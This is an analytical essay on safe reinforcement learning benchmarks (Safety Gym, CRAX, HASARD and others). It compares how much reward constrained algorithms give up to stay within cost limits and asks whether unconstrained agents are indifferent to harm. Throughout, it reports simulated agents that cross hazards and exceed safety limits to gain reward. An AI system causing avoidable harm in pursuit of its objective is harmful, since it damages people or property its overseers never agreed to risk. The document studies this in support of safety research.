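These are not fully independent replications. GUARD reuses Safety Gym's code, and CRAX takes half its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, although it makes the navigation tasks harder. Tristan Tomilin is lead author on both CRAX and HASARD.

The suites' designers also assumed that a good benchmark should make reward conflict with safety. HASARD's designers deliberately attached costs to greedy strategies, and CRAX's designers wanted high reward to bring more cost in most cases. As with Safety Gym, the results therefore don't show how common such conflicts are elsewhere.

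Unconstrained agents also exceeded the limits in HASARD, which uses a different simulator, images instead of lidar, and a different implementation of PPO. The result therefore doesn't depend on MuJoCo or on one group's training code.

### What three runs can establish

CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could measure how much results depend on the number of seeds. They trained PPO and seven constrained algorithms with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks, then calculated the 95 percent confidence interval for different numbers of seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it by smaller amounts.

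A narrow interval can also be misleading. In Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019. If their results were uncertain by 40 percent, PPO's average cost in an environment would have to exceed about 42 for the whole interval to be above the limit of 25. Most of the Safety Gym environments probably pass this test, since their costs reached far higher levels. PointPush1 is less certain because its cost axis ends at 60.

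Comparisons between PPO and TRPO are less reliable. With that much uncertainty in each algorithm's result, a difference of 30 or 40 percent in one environment is little evidence that the algorithms differ. Averages over six environments have an uncertainty of about 16 percent if the errors are independent, which is still far too large to rank the two algorithms by cost rates that differ by 3 percent.

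The 40 percent figure is only a rough guide to Safety Gym because it averages over reward and cost, over algorithms that are mostly constrained ones, and over tasks that vary widely. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5 percent in Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30 percent in Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The results for Goal in Safety Gym may therefore be more reliable than the average suggests.

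Even ten seeds may be too few for some tasks. The levels of Humanoid Velocity have different speed limits, but PPO doesn't use the limit in training, so its return should be about the same at each level. It was 5,376 at level 1, 5,966 at level 2 and 2,583 at level 3. PPO's cost also halved at level 3, although the speed limit there is half as high and the same gait would have exceeded it more often. The most likely explanation is that more of the agents trained at level 3 failed to learn to run well.

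## How much reward safer behaviour gives up

An unconstrained agent's cost includes both harm that the task requires and harm the agent could have avoided. To separate them, researchers train agents on the same task with a penalty or a cost limit. If a constrained agent earns about as much return at a much lower cost, most of the unconstrained agent's harm was avoidable. If it earns much less, safe behaviour may really earn less return, or the agent may have learned badly. A constrained agent's return is therefore only a lower bound on what is possible at that cost.

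### How a penalty or a limit enters training

The simplest method is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight w before training, and the agent maximises the sum of rₜ − w·cₜ instead of reward alone. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a well-chosen weight doesn't keep cost within a limit throughout training.

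In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a penalty weight of 1 on every task. In Point Goal at level 1, the agent's cost was 10, well below the limit of 25, and its return was 27.1, compared with 36.6 for unconstrained PPO. In Point Push at the same level, its cost was 151, and its return was still less than half of unconstrained PPO's. Across all tasks and levels, the same weight produced costs from 0.4 to 418.

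Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They solve the problem

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − d)

where J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected episodic cost, d the cost limit and λ the penalty weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records its average cost.
2. PPO or TRPO updates the network to increase reward minus λ times cost.
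3. The algorithm updates the weight to λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

If η is 0.01 and the limit is 25, one update raises the weight by 0.75 when the agent's cost is 100 and lowers it by 0.1 when the cost is 15. The weight settles only when cost equals the limit, or when the weight is zero and cost is below the limit. A Lagrangian agent that works as intended therefore incurs cost right up to the limit whenever harm helps it earn reward. Its final weight estimates how much more return it would earn if the limit were one unit higher.

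The weight responds to past violations, so it lags behind the agent's behaviour, and cost tends to swing above and below the limit. PID-Lagrangian methods reduce the swings by also reacting to the current violation and to how fast cost is changing. Ji and colleagues found that cost was far above the limit for less of training with their PID version than with PPO-Lagrangian.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new trade-off at every update instead of carrying a weight forward. From a batch of experience, it estimates the gradients of return and cost, g_r and g_c. It then looks for the change Δ in the network's weights that solves

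maximise g_r · Δ subject to J_c + g_c · Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

The last condition is TRPO's limit on how far the policy may move, and the matrix F measures how strongly the network's weights affect the action probabilities. If no change within that distance can bring the predicted cost under the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. The predictions assume that return and cost change linearly with the network's weights. CPO fails to meet the cost limit in nearly all Safety Gym environments, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

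### The 2019 comparison

Across the 18 Safety Gym environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24 percent of PPO's return and had 2.6 percent of its excess cost. CPO earned 78 percent of PPO's return and had 59 percent of its excess cost. The table breaks down Ray and colleagues' averages, with PPO's value set to 1.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO excess cost |
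|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Level 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Level 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Point | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Doggo | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The figure of 2.6 percent counts only cost above the 25 that the agent was allowed, so it doesn't mean that PPO-Lagrangian eliminated 97 percent of the harm. Over all of training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 24.5 percent of PPO's, which means it caused about three quarters less harm.

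Ray and colleagues conclude that reward and cost trade off meaningfully. These numbers suggest a steep trade-off, but the results for the Doggo robot contribute a lot to the average loss. Without Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return rises from 24 to 36 percent of PPO's. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and do the tasks with this robot, while the Lagrangian agents earned almost no reward. Ray and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn safe locomotion and call for better algorithms.

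With the Point robot, how much return CPO gives up depends on which unconstrained agent it is compared with. CPO earned the same average return as PPO with about a third of the excess cost, which suggests that much of PPO's harm was avoidable. However, CPO is built on TRPO, which earned 44 percent more return than PPO. Compared with TRPO, CPO gave up about 30 percent of the return.

### When a constrained agent does worse than a parked robot

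OmniSafe publishes absolute scores, which allow a stricter test. The limit applies to average cost, so an operator could meet it without safety training by running the unconstrained agent in some episodes and keeping the robot still in the rest. A stationary robot gets no reward. It incurs no cost in Goal and little or none in Button, where a moving gremlin might touch it. If TRPO gets a reward of R at a cost of C, running it in a fraction c/C of episodes gives an average reward of R × c/C at an average cost of c.

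The table compares TRPO-Lagrangian with this part-time TRPO at the same average cost.

| Task | TRPO: return, cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | Part-time TRPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.2, 46 | 18.5, 23 | 13.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 36.6, 56 | 27.0, 27 | 17.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 25.6, 202 | 4.6, 26 | 3.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 32.2, 191 | 3.7, 40 | 6.7 |
| PointButton1 | 30.6, 134 | 6.9, 31 | 7.1 |
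| PointButton2 | 28.8, 170 | 5.4, 25 | 4.2 |
| CarButton1 | 22.0, 343 | −0.4, 38 | 2.4 |
| CarButton2 | 20.5, 316 | −1.7, 20 | 1.3 |

In the two Goal tasks at level 1, TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 70 percent of TRPO's return at roughly half the cost, which is clearly better than running TRPO part of the time and parking the robot for the rest. In the level 2 Goal tasks and all the Button tasks, it lost most or all of the return. Its return was close to that of part-time TRPO in the three Point tasks in this group, and well below it in CarGoal2 and both CarButton tasks. We can't use those last three results to measure how much reward safety requires, because parking the robot part of the time would have done better.

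Since reward here depends on the distance to the target, a robot with a negative return has ended up further from its target than it started. It may have learned to drive away from the crowded part of the floor, which reduces cost and is much easier to learn than steering between obstacles.

Another method in OmniSafe's results did better on the hard tasks. It appears to end an episode when the total cost reaches 25, since many of its costs are exactly 25 with no variation. Ending the episode removes any reward the agent could have earned later, so the agent has a reason to avoid harm, as it does in HASARD's severe tasks. With TRPO as the base algorithm, the method's return was 8.6 in PointGoal2 and 4.3 in CarButton1. Across the two level 2 Goal tasks and the four Button tasks, its return per unit of cost was 1.7 to 3.1 times TRPO's. By this measure, 40 to 68 percent of the harm TRPO did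 per unit of reward was avoidable.

### Constrained agents that earned more than PPO

In some Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a constrained agent stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than unconstrained PPO. Ji and colleagues report that in RacecarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 19 percent more than PPO, with a cost of 19 compared with PPO's 106. In CarPush1, it earned 38 percent more, with a cost of about 18. In PointPush1, RCPO, another Lagrangian method, earned 5.3 times PPO's reward, with a cost of about 24.

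A safety constraint can't raise the best possible return, because every policy that satisfies it is also available to an unconstrained agent. PPO must therefore have fallen short of the best policy in the tasks where constrained agents earned more reward. In Push, PPO hardly learned to move the box, so the ratio of 5.3 is weak evidence about safety. The Racecar result is more useful because PPO did learn to reach goals, although TRPO-Lagrangian's advantage may come from TRPO rather than the constraint.

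CRAX offers stronger evidence because it trained agents for longer and used more seeds. Its constrained algorithms also include FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO. FOCOPS finds a good constrained update to the action probabilities, then adjusts the network to match it. P3O adds a cost penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit. CRPO has no penalty weight. It updates the network to raise reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to lower cost otherwise.

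The table gives Tomilin and colleagues' scores for the six level 1 tasks in which PPO exceeded the limit. The last column lists the constrained agent with the highest return among those whose cost was about 25 or less.

| Task | PPO: return, cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost | Best constrained agent: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6, 100 | 34.3, 25 | FOCOPS: 37.2, 25 |
| Point Push | 64.5, 228 | 26.6, 18 | FOCOPS: 64.3, 24 |
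| Reacher Reach | 206, 85 | 100, 24 | FOCOPS: 149, 25 |
| Point Circle | 127, 45 | 90, 25 | CRPO: 115, 25 |
| Spider Lift | 16.8, 60 | 15.5, 10 | P3O: 16.6, 12 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376, 1,153 | 2,443, 12 | PPO-Lagrangian: 2,443, 12 |

The table omits one higher score in Reacher Reach, the 177 earned by PPOSauté, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. In a separate set of three runs with the same settings, PPOSauté earned only 25.

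FOCOPS matched PPO's return with a quarter of the cost in Point Goal and about a ninth in Point Push, though its Point Goal cost of 25.1 was slightly over the limit. Most of PPO's cost in both tasks was therefore not needed to achieve that return. The Point Goal result is consistent with the floor's geometry, which suggests that driving round every hazard adds only about 3 percent to the distance.

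Two plotted episodes from Point Goal show how a constrained agent can behave more safely while giving up little reward. A CRPO agent steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while a PPO agent drove straight through them and reached 33. The researchers chose this single pair of episodes, but CRPO's average return was also close to PPO's, at 91 percent.

Two features of the table may make safer behaviour appear to give up less reward than it does. First, the table shows the best of several algorithms, picked after seeing the results, which favours lucky runs. No single algorithm did well everywhere, and FOCOPS earned only 0.4 in Spider Lift. Second, the cost of a round hazard in CRAX falls to zero at its edge, so an agent can lower its cost by crossing nearer the edge without spending much less time inside.

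In Point Goal at levels 2 and 3, FOCOPS, P3O and PPOSauté each earned at least twice as much reward as PPO, while the other constrained agents earned less than PPO. Those three results would be an even more striking example, but they are hard to trust, and Tomilin and colleagues don't explain why the constrained agents differ so much.

### How much of the loss comes from poor learning

PPO met the limit in two CRAX tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at level 1. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS never exceeded it during training either, but the agents' returns still differed widely. In Humanoid Height, PPO's return was 5,230 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 2,793. In Walker Pathway, PPO's return was 8,262, and the constrained agents' returns ranged from 877 to 9,137. Because PPO already met the limit, safety can't account for differences this large.

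The result for PPO-Lagrangian in Humanoid Height is especially odd. Its penalty weight starts at zero and rises only when cost is too high, so without violations it should train just like PPO. One possible reason is that CRAX compares cost per step with the limit, so a humanoid that falls early could raise the weight without exceeding the limit for the episode. Another is that PPO's score at level 1 may have been high by chance, since PPO earned 3,532 and 3,868 at levels 2 and 3 of the same task, which differ only in a height limit that PPO doesn't use.

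Ordinary training settings also had a large effect on returns. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps. In Point Push, they lowered PPO's clip setting, which is meant to limit how much each update changes action probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, while their safety costs stayed at about 25.

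Another setting, the entropy coefficient, determines how much the agent is rewarded for varying its actions, which encourages exploration. Raising it from 0 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return in Point Push from 4.7 to 70.1, again with a cost of about 25. The settings that control the constraint mattered much less for most methods. They changed return by at most a factor of about 2.5 for PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O.

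These agents earned more than unconstrained PPO's 64.5, but Tomilin and colleagues didn't retune unconstrained PPO, which used a clip setting of 0.3. With a setting of 0.1, it might also have earned 81 or more, so the comparison doesn't show that the limit improved performance. PPO's published return is therefore not the most an unconstrained agent can earn, and the loss from the limit in Point Push is unknown. The sweep does show that an agent can earn 81 at a cost of 25, so the loss of more than half in the main results came from poor settings.

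The sweep left a larger gap in Reacher Reach. FOCOPS had the best result there, a return of 131 at a cost of 24, compared with PPO's return of 206. A robot arm can't always go around a hazard, because any part of it that overlaps one incurs cost. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, although at level 2, which has more hazards, CRPO kept 92 percent of PPO's return while staying within the cost limit.

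Learning the task first and safety afterwards could help if constrained agents fail because they become cautious too early. Tomilin and colleagues tested this at level 3 by training unconstrained PPO for half the steps and then continuing with a constrained algorithm. This improved results in Walker Pathway, where agents constrained from the start had been too cautious to use their full allowance, but not in Point Goal or Reacher Reach. In Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit after the switch, so unsafe behaviour learned in the first half seems to have been hard to remove.

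Uncertainty about cost can also make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, trained CPO in thousands of simulated environments at once. To allow for errors in the cost estimate, they added a safety margin and required

estimated cost + margin ≤ 25

Part of the margin covers sampling error and shrinks as the number of environments grows. The table shows their results for the Goal task with eight seeds and costs sampled directly from the environments.

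| Environments | Point: return, cost | Point without margin: return, cost | Car: return, cost | Car without margin: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.6, 14 | 14.6, 27 | 18.5, 14 | 25.1, 29 |
| 4,000 | 13.4, 20 | 17.3, 26 | 24.4, 18 | 27.6, 27 |
| 8,000 | 18.8, 21 | 21.2, 27 | 29.6, 21 | 32.2, 27 |

The margin reduced Point's return by about half with 2,000 environments and by 11 percent with 8,000. Point therefore gave up much less return to meet the same limit when the cost estimate was better. But returns also rose without the margin, because each update used four times as much data. Lim and Yoo trained no unconstrained agent, so their results don't show how much the limit itself reduced return.

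### Tasks in which the loss is built in

In the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98 percent compared with PPO, but also reduced return by 45 percent. Much of the lost return follows directly from the speed threshold, so better training can recover only part of it.

In HalfCheetah, the reward at each step is roughly the agent's forward speed. The speed threshold is 3.21, so an agent that always stays below it can earn at most about 3,210 in 1,000 steps. In OmniSafe's results, unconstrained PPO earned 6,922, so staying under the threshold means giving up at least 54 percent of that return. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,946, or 92 percent of the most a compliant agent could earn, so better learning could add little without exceeding the threshold.

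Humanoid loses less reward because the agent also earns some for staying upright, which the speed limit doesn't prevent. PPO-Lagrangian kept 73 percent of PPO's return there, with a cost of 6 instead of PPO's 960. But even in velocity tasks, some of the loss can come from poor learning. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity at level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earned 844 with a cost of 15, while CRPO earned 2,846 with a cost of 36. CRPO exceeded the cost limit, but 21 more unsafe steps out of 2,000 can hardly explain a return more than three times as high.

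In Circle, safer behaviour gives up more reward at each higher difficulty level, because the boundary moves inwards and the agent has to leave more of the most rewarding path. Tomilin and colleagues' CRPO agent kept its cost at about 25 on all three levels, while its return fell from 90 percent of PPO's at level 1 to 70 percent at level 2 and 53 percent at level 3.

In Spider Lift, the amount of return given up for safety depends on the level. At level 1, the six-legged robot has to keep two feet off the floor, and P3O did so with almost no loss of return. At level 3, only the two centre feet may touch the floor. PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 136, while no agent that met the cost limit had a return above 0.1. Walking on only the two centre feet may be impossible for this robot, or too hard for any of the algorithms to learn.

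### Looser and stricter limits

A single limit gives only one point on the cost-return curve, which here plots the highest possible return at each permitted cost. An operator who has one policy with a cost of 10 and another with a cost of 40 can alternate between them and earn the average of their returns at an average cost of 25, so the best return at 25 must be at least that high. The same holds for any two policies. Each further unit of permitted cost can therefore add no more return than the one before it, and the curve tends to flatten as cost rises.

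Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased return. An unconstrained agent operates where additional harm adds the least reward. A moderate limit can therefore remove a lot of harm with little loss of reward, even in tasks where removing the last of it would greatly reduce reward.

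In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit to zero, arguing that a positive limit makes no sense when any violation would be a catastrophe. With a limit of zero, the penalty weight in Lagrangian methods can rise but never fall, because cost can't be negative. An agent that becomes too cautious therefore stays that way.

CPO has a different problem when the cost limit is zero. It spends much of its training in recovery steps, which reduce cost as quickly as possible, regardless of reward. If, to earn reward, the agent must pass through a place where it could also do something harmful, the best policy is to go there and avoid the harmful action. But the quickest way to reduce cost may be to stop going there. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small example that CPO can then never reach the best safe policy.

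Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75 percent in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. They compared it with ten constrained algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million training steps. The table gives some of the results for Point Goal at level 2.

| Agent | Return | Cost | Episodes without any cost |
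|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

SB-TRPO combined a positive return with a fairly low cost, while CPO's negative return suggests that it learned to drive away from the goals. But none of these agents came close to the return of about 25 that unconstrained agents earn in this task. If OmniSafe's TRPO agent ran in 9 percent of episodes and stayed still in the rest, it would earn an average return of about 2.3 at an average cost of 18, with no cost in at least 91 percent of episodes. We can therefore learn little from even the best of these results about how much reward an agent has to give up to be safe in PointGoal2.

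Strict safety was easier to achieve in other tasks. In the Hopper velocity task, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 860 with almost no violations, while the CUP algorithm earned 1,400 at an average cost of 0.43. In Car Circle at level 2, 99 percent of SB-TRPO's episodes had zero cost and it earned a reward of 7.5, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 13 at a cost of 18.

Wagner and colleagues also gave the other algorithms a limit of 15. In the velocity tasks and Car Circle, those agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. In the harder tasks, they earned modestly more but became clearly less safe. No algorithm was close to perfectly safe in the Goal and Push tasks at level 2, so it remains unknown how much reward an agent could earn there without causing any harm.

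## What the results say about indifference to harm

An agent is indifferent to an unsafe element if moving or removing it would not change the agent's behaviour, except where the element physically affects the task. Hazards have no physical effect, so a robot that is indifferent to them would take the same route whether or not a hazard lay across it. Pillars block the robot, so an agent could learn to steer around them and still be indifferent to hitting them. The published results fit indifference to hazards well, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

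### Four explanations for a high cost

An agent that incurs high cost may be indifferent to harm, but it might also seek out harm, cause it by accident because it steers badly, or cause it because harmful behaviour earns more reward. These explanations lead to different predictions, and earlier results are relevant to each.

| Explanation | Prediction | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Moving the unsafe element changes cost but not behaviour | In CRAX's Point Circle, PPO's return was 127 at all three levels, while its cost rose from 45 to 99 as the boundary moved inwards |
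| Seeking harm | Cost is well above what the layout would produce by chance | In PointGoal1, PPO's cost was 48, less than half the floor-area estimate |
| Poor control | Cost falls as the agent becomes more skilled | In CarButton1, MPO earned more than PPO and had a lower cost |
| Harm that earns reward | Cost falls when the harmful behaviour stops paying | In HASARD's Armament Burden, PPO stopped overloading itself once that meant losing its weapons |

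The Circle result comes closest to the definition, although Tomilin and colleagues trained new agents at each level instead of moving the boundary for an agent they had already trained.

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. In the velocity tasks, speed earns reward, and the agent is also indifferent to the threshold, because nothing in its training would change if the threshold were different. Poor control is harder to separate from indifference. In CRAX's Point Goal, a constrained agent earned about as much reward as PPO with a quarter of the safety cost, so the robot and its sensors are good enough to avoid hazards. PPO may still lack the skill, but if so, that is because its training didn't reward avoiding hazards.

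### What a direct test would involve

Let h be the robot's hazard readings and x everything else it observes. Under the strictest definition, an indifferent policy π gives every action a the same probability whatever the hazard readings are:

π(a | x, h) = π(a | x, h′) for all h and h′

A trained network would almost certainly fail this test, even if it had learned nothing about avoiding hazards. Its connections to the hazard inputs start with random values, and training on reward does little to remove them, so the readings would still affect the robot's movements without making it safer. A more useful test is whether the agent's response to the readings lowers its cost.

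To test whether a trained agent is indifferent to hazards, a researcher could run it twice on the same set of layouts, once with the true hazard readings and once with readings taken from a different layout. If the average cost is the same, the agent isn't using the readings to avoid hazards. If it is lower with the true readings, the agent avoids hazards to some extent, and if it is higher, the agent is drawn to them. Swapping the readings is better than setting them to zero, because an agent trained among hazards has rarely received readings that show none.

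The nearest published experiment is in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021). Grbic and Risi used PPO to train a robot on a modified Goal task with no hazards, then froze the policy and ran it among 24 hazards, laid out in a five-by-five grid with an empty center. They expected frequent collisions and wanted them as training data for a second network. A series of frames shows the robot driving over a hazard under the frozen policy, but they don't report how often this happened, so we can't compare the policy with one trained among hazards.

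The experiment also has a technical problem as a test of indifference. With no hazards present, the hazard readings were presumably zero throughout the first phase. The update to a connection in a network's first layer is proportional to its input, so the connections from the hazard sensors would have kept their random starting values. When hazards appeared, those connections would have fed arbitrary signals into the policy. An agent trained at level 0 and run at level 1 would have the same problem. A researcher could avoid it by supplying made-up hazard readings during training, so the network learns to do the task despite them.

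### The designers put the hazards in the way

One objection is that the results were built into the environments, because Safety Gym's designers wanted reward and safety to conflict. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), which uses PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 as tests, notes that the hazards "often lay in the path to the goal". An agent that drives straight to the goal will cross some of them.

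The built-in conflict makes the amount of harm a poor guide to other settings. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the agents are indifferent to harm, because the conflict in the Goal task is very small. We can estimate its size by calculating the smallest penalty that would make a detour worthwhile.

PPO's return in PointGoal1 was about 26 over 1,000 steps, or 0.026 per step. In the worst case, when the direct path goes through the centre of an isolated hazard, going round the edge at the same speed takes (π − 2)/2 ≈ 0.57 extra steps for every unsafe step avoided. The penalty per unsafe step at which the robot would break even is therefore about

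0.57 × 0.026 ≈ 0.015

For an average crossing, the detour adds 0.27 steps of driving per unsafe step avoided, and the break-even penalty is about 0.007. Even at the higher figure, the penalties for all 48 of PPO's unsafe steps would add up to about 0.7, less than 3 percent of its return. These figures assume perfect steering, and PPO might not learn from such a small penalty. But they show that the designers didn't force a hard choice on the agent, because even a very slight preference for avoiding hazards would have justified a detour.

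The objection is much stronger for the velocity tasks, where the developers set the threshold at half of PPO's own top speed.

### The designers knew what they had left out

Another objection is that Ray and colleagues had a cost function and deliberately left it out of the reward for PPO and TRPO. People usually worry that designers of real systems will forget something or fail to foresee it, and a deliberate omission may seem a poor model of that.

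PPO's updates depend on observations, actions and rewards, so they are the same whether the designers wrote a cost function and withheld it from the agent or never thought of one. Deliberately withholding the cost function is the only practical way to run the experiment, because researchers can't count a harm that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can fix a known omission by adding a constraint, which is how constrained agents in Safety Gym reduce their cost. Those agents' results don't show what happens to harm that neither the reward nor the cost covers. Logging how often constrained agents hit the vase in Goal1, which counts toward neither, would provide some evidence on whether training to avoid hazards makes an agent more careful around other objects. The incentives suggest it doesn't, except where the vase is near a hazard.

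Some methods don't require designers to list every danger in advance. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) train agents from human feedback in environments where the agent doesn't initially know which states are unsafe. People judge hypothetical behaviour, so the agent can learn that a state is unsafe without entering it, though the people giving feedback must still recognise the danger.

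### A hazard is only a mark on the floor

Calling a hazard harmful is also a convention, since crossing one damages nothing. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), which uses the suite, describes entering an unsafe zone as "not deadly" but "not desired".

Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's creators, explains in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that fields such as nuclear and aerospace engineering separate losses, which are harms that have occurred, from hazards, which are conditions likely to lead to losses if nobody controls them. By these definitions, a robot inside one of Safety Gym's circles has been exposed to a hazard but hasn't caused a loss. Achiam calls the suite's hazards "crude representations" of those found in robotics. He considers the benchmark useful for judging whether a learning procedure is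 well designed, but not whether a system is safe to deploy.

The hazards are circles that have no effect on the robot or its task, so the results can't show how serious the harm would be outside the simulation. The lack of effect does help in testing indifference. If driving through a hazard damaged the robot, an agent might avoid hazards just to keep earning reward. Here, any consistent avoidance would have to come from something else in the agent's training.

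The convention limits what "indifference" can mean here. PPO senses the hazard circles but gets no information that they are dangerous, so it can't distinguish them from harmless patterns on the floor. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about agents that have never learned that something is harmful. These experiments don't cover agents that have learned this but still have no incentive to avoid the harm.

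### The case for stating safety requirements separately

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping safety separate from the reward, although adding it to the reward is one response to an agent that ignores whatever its reward leaves out. In engineering, making a system safe means keeping it away from conditions that lead to harm, which is naturally a constraint on its behaviour. A single reward function would replace that constraint with a penalty, and nobody can check the penalty's weight in advance.

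"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that safety requirements usually have a point at which they are satisfied, and that reducing cost beyond it no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit specifies that point directly. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps several goals separate, but it has no standard equivalent of a cost limit.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that two other ways of defining safety are inadequate. Some methods define safety through the return itself, for example by requiring a minimum return or limiting how much it varies. This confuses doing the task well with doing it safely. An agent in Goal could have a high and steady return while crossing hazards in every episode. Other methods define safety as never entering a state from which the agent can't get back. That rules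 out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, and it would permit crossing a hazard, since the robot can always drive back out.

Ray and colleagues then consider the criticism that their approach, constrained reinforcement learning, only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent, just as a mistake in the reward can. Much AI safety research tries to reduce the need for hand-written specifications, for instance by learning rewards from people's judgements.

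They argue that the two approaches are compatible because the techniques used to learn a reward function from human data can also be used to learn a cost function. They also conjecture that keeping reward and cost separate makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

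Grbic and Risi's experiment gives this conjecture some support. Their second network, which they call an instinct, observes the action that the main policy proposes and can replace it wholly or partly with its own. The final action is

m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action)

where the instinct chooses m, between 0 and 1. In training, the instinct earned more when it left the policy in control and the robot made progress, but progress inside a hazard counted heavily against it. Grbic and Risi trained it on the Goal task and then paired it with new, untrained policies on tasks with buttons and boxes.

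On the button task, the agent with an instinct had a median of 608 hazard collisions per training run. A run had about 64,500 episodes, so if the count covers all of them, the agent averaged roughly one collision per hundred episodes. Two comparison agents without an instinct, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained on the Goal task with hazards, collided far more often. The pre-trained agent collided less than the one trained from scratch, so hazard avoidance also carried over within a single network, but less effectively.

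The test was fairly easy, because hazards produced the same kind of sensor readings in every task and the main policies also received a penalty for entering them. A learned way of avoiding hazards carried over, rather than a learned cost function of the kind Ray and colleagues had in mind.

The original critique still applies, because constraints help designers weigh a known harm against reward but don't help them notice a harm they have missed. Achiam partly agrees. He thinks even the best constrained algorithm couldn't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless somebody had first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers. But he objects to the conclusion that researchers should abandon explicit specifications because they are hard to get right. Other engineering fields have spent decades developing procedures for finding hazards, and he thinks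 AI safety researchers should adapt them.

### Hubinger and Shah on what Safety Gym studies

Ray and colleagues' paper has the term "safe exploration" in its title. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier grouped accident risks by their source, with safe exploration under undesirable behaviour during learning and side effects under having the wrong objective. A robot that breaks vases on its way to a goal could belong in either group.

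The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated this in 2019 and 2020. Hubinger set out his view in two posts, the second of which clarified the first, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2020 Newsletter*.

In the first post, Hubinger described Safety Gym as an example of research on avoiding traps in the environment. He thought much of this work could be seen as limiting the exploration an agent does to get better at pursuing its current goal. His main concern was that such exploration makes an agent more capable without helping anyone find out whether its goal is the right one.

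Shah replied that Hubinger was mixing up two kinds of exploration. Across-episode exploration is variation that a human-designed algorithm adds to give the agent more to learn from. In within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information because doing so helps it in the current episode. Shah added that safe exploration in machine learning usually means the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident.

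He described Safety Gym differently. In his view, the proposal is to specify an objective as a reward plus constraints, because combining them into one reward requires a trade-off that is hard to set. A separate proposal is to count violations throughout training, not only at the end. He disagreed that the algorithms restrain exploration. He thought they were meant to improve it, so that an agent that has hit a wall and violated a constraint doesn't forget and hit the wall again.

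In his second post, Hubinger adopted Shah's distinction but questioned the idea of an accidental mistake. If an accident is any failure the engineer didn't intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is a failure the model didn't intend, the term applies only to models that have intentions, and preventing such failures just means making the model more capable. If it is anything that scores badly on the training objective, every failure to generalise counts. He proposed defining safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration so that gathering data reduces the reward less.

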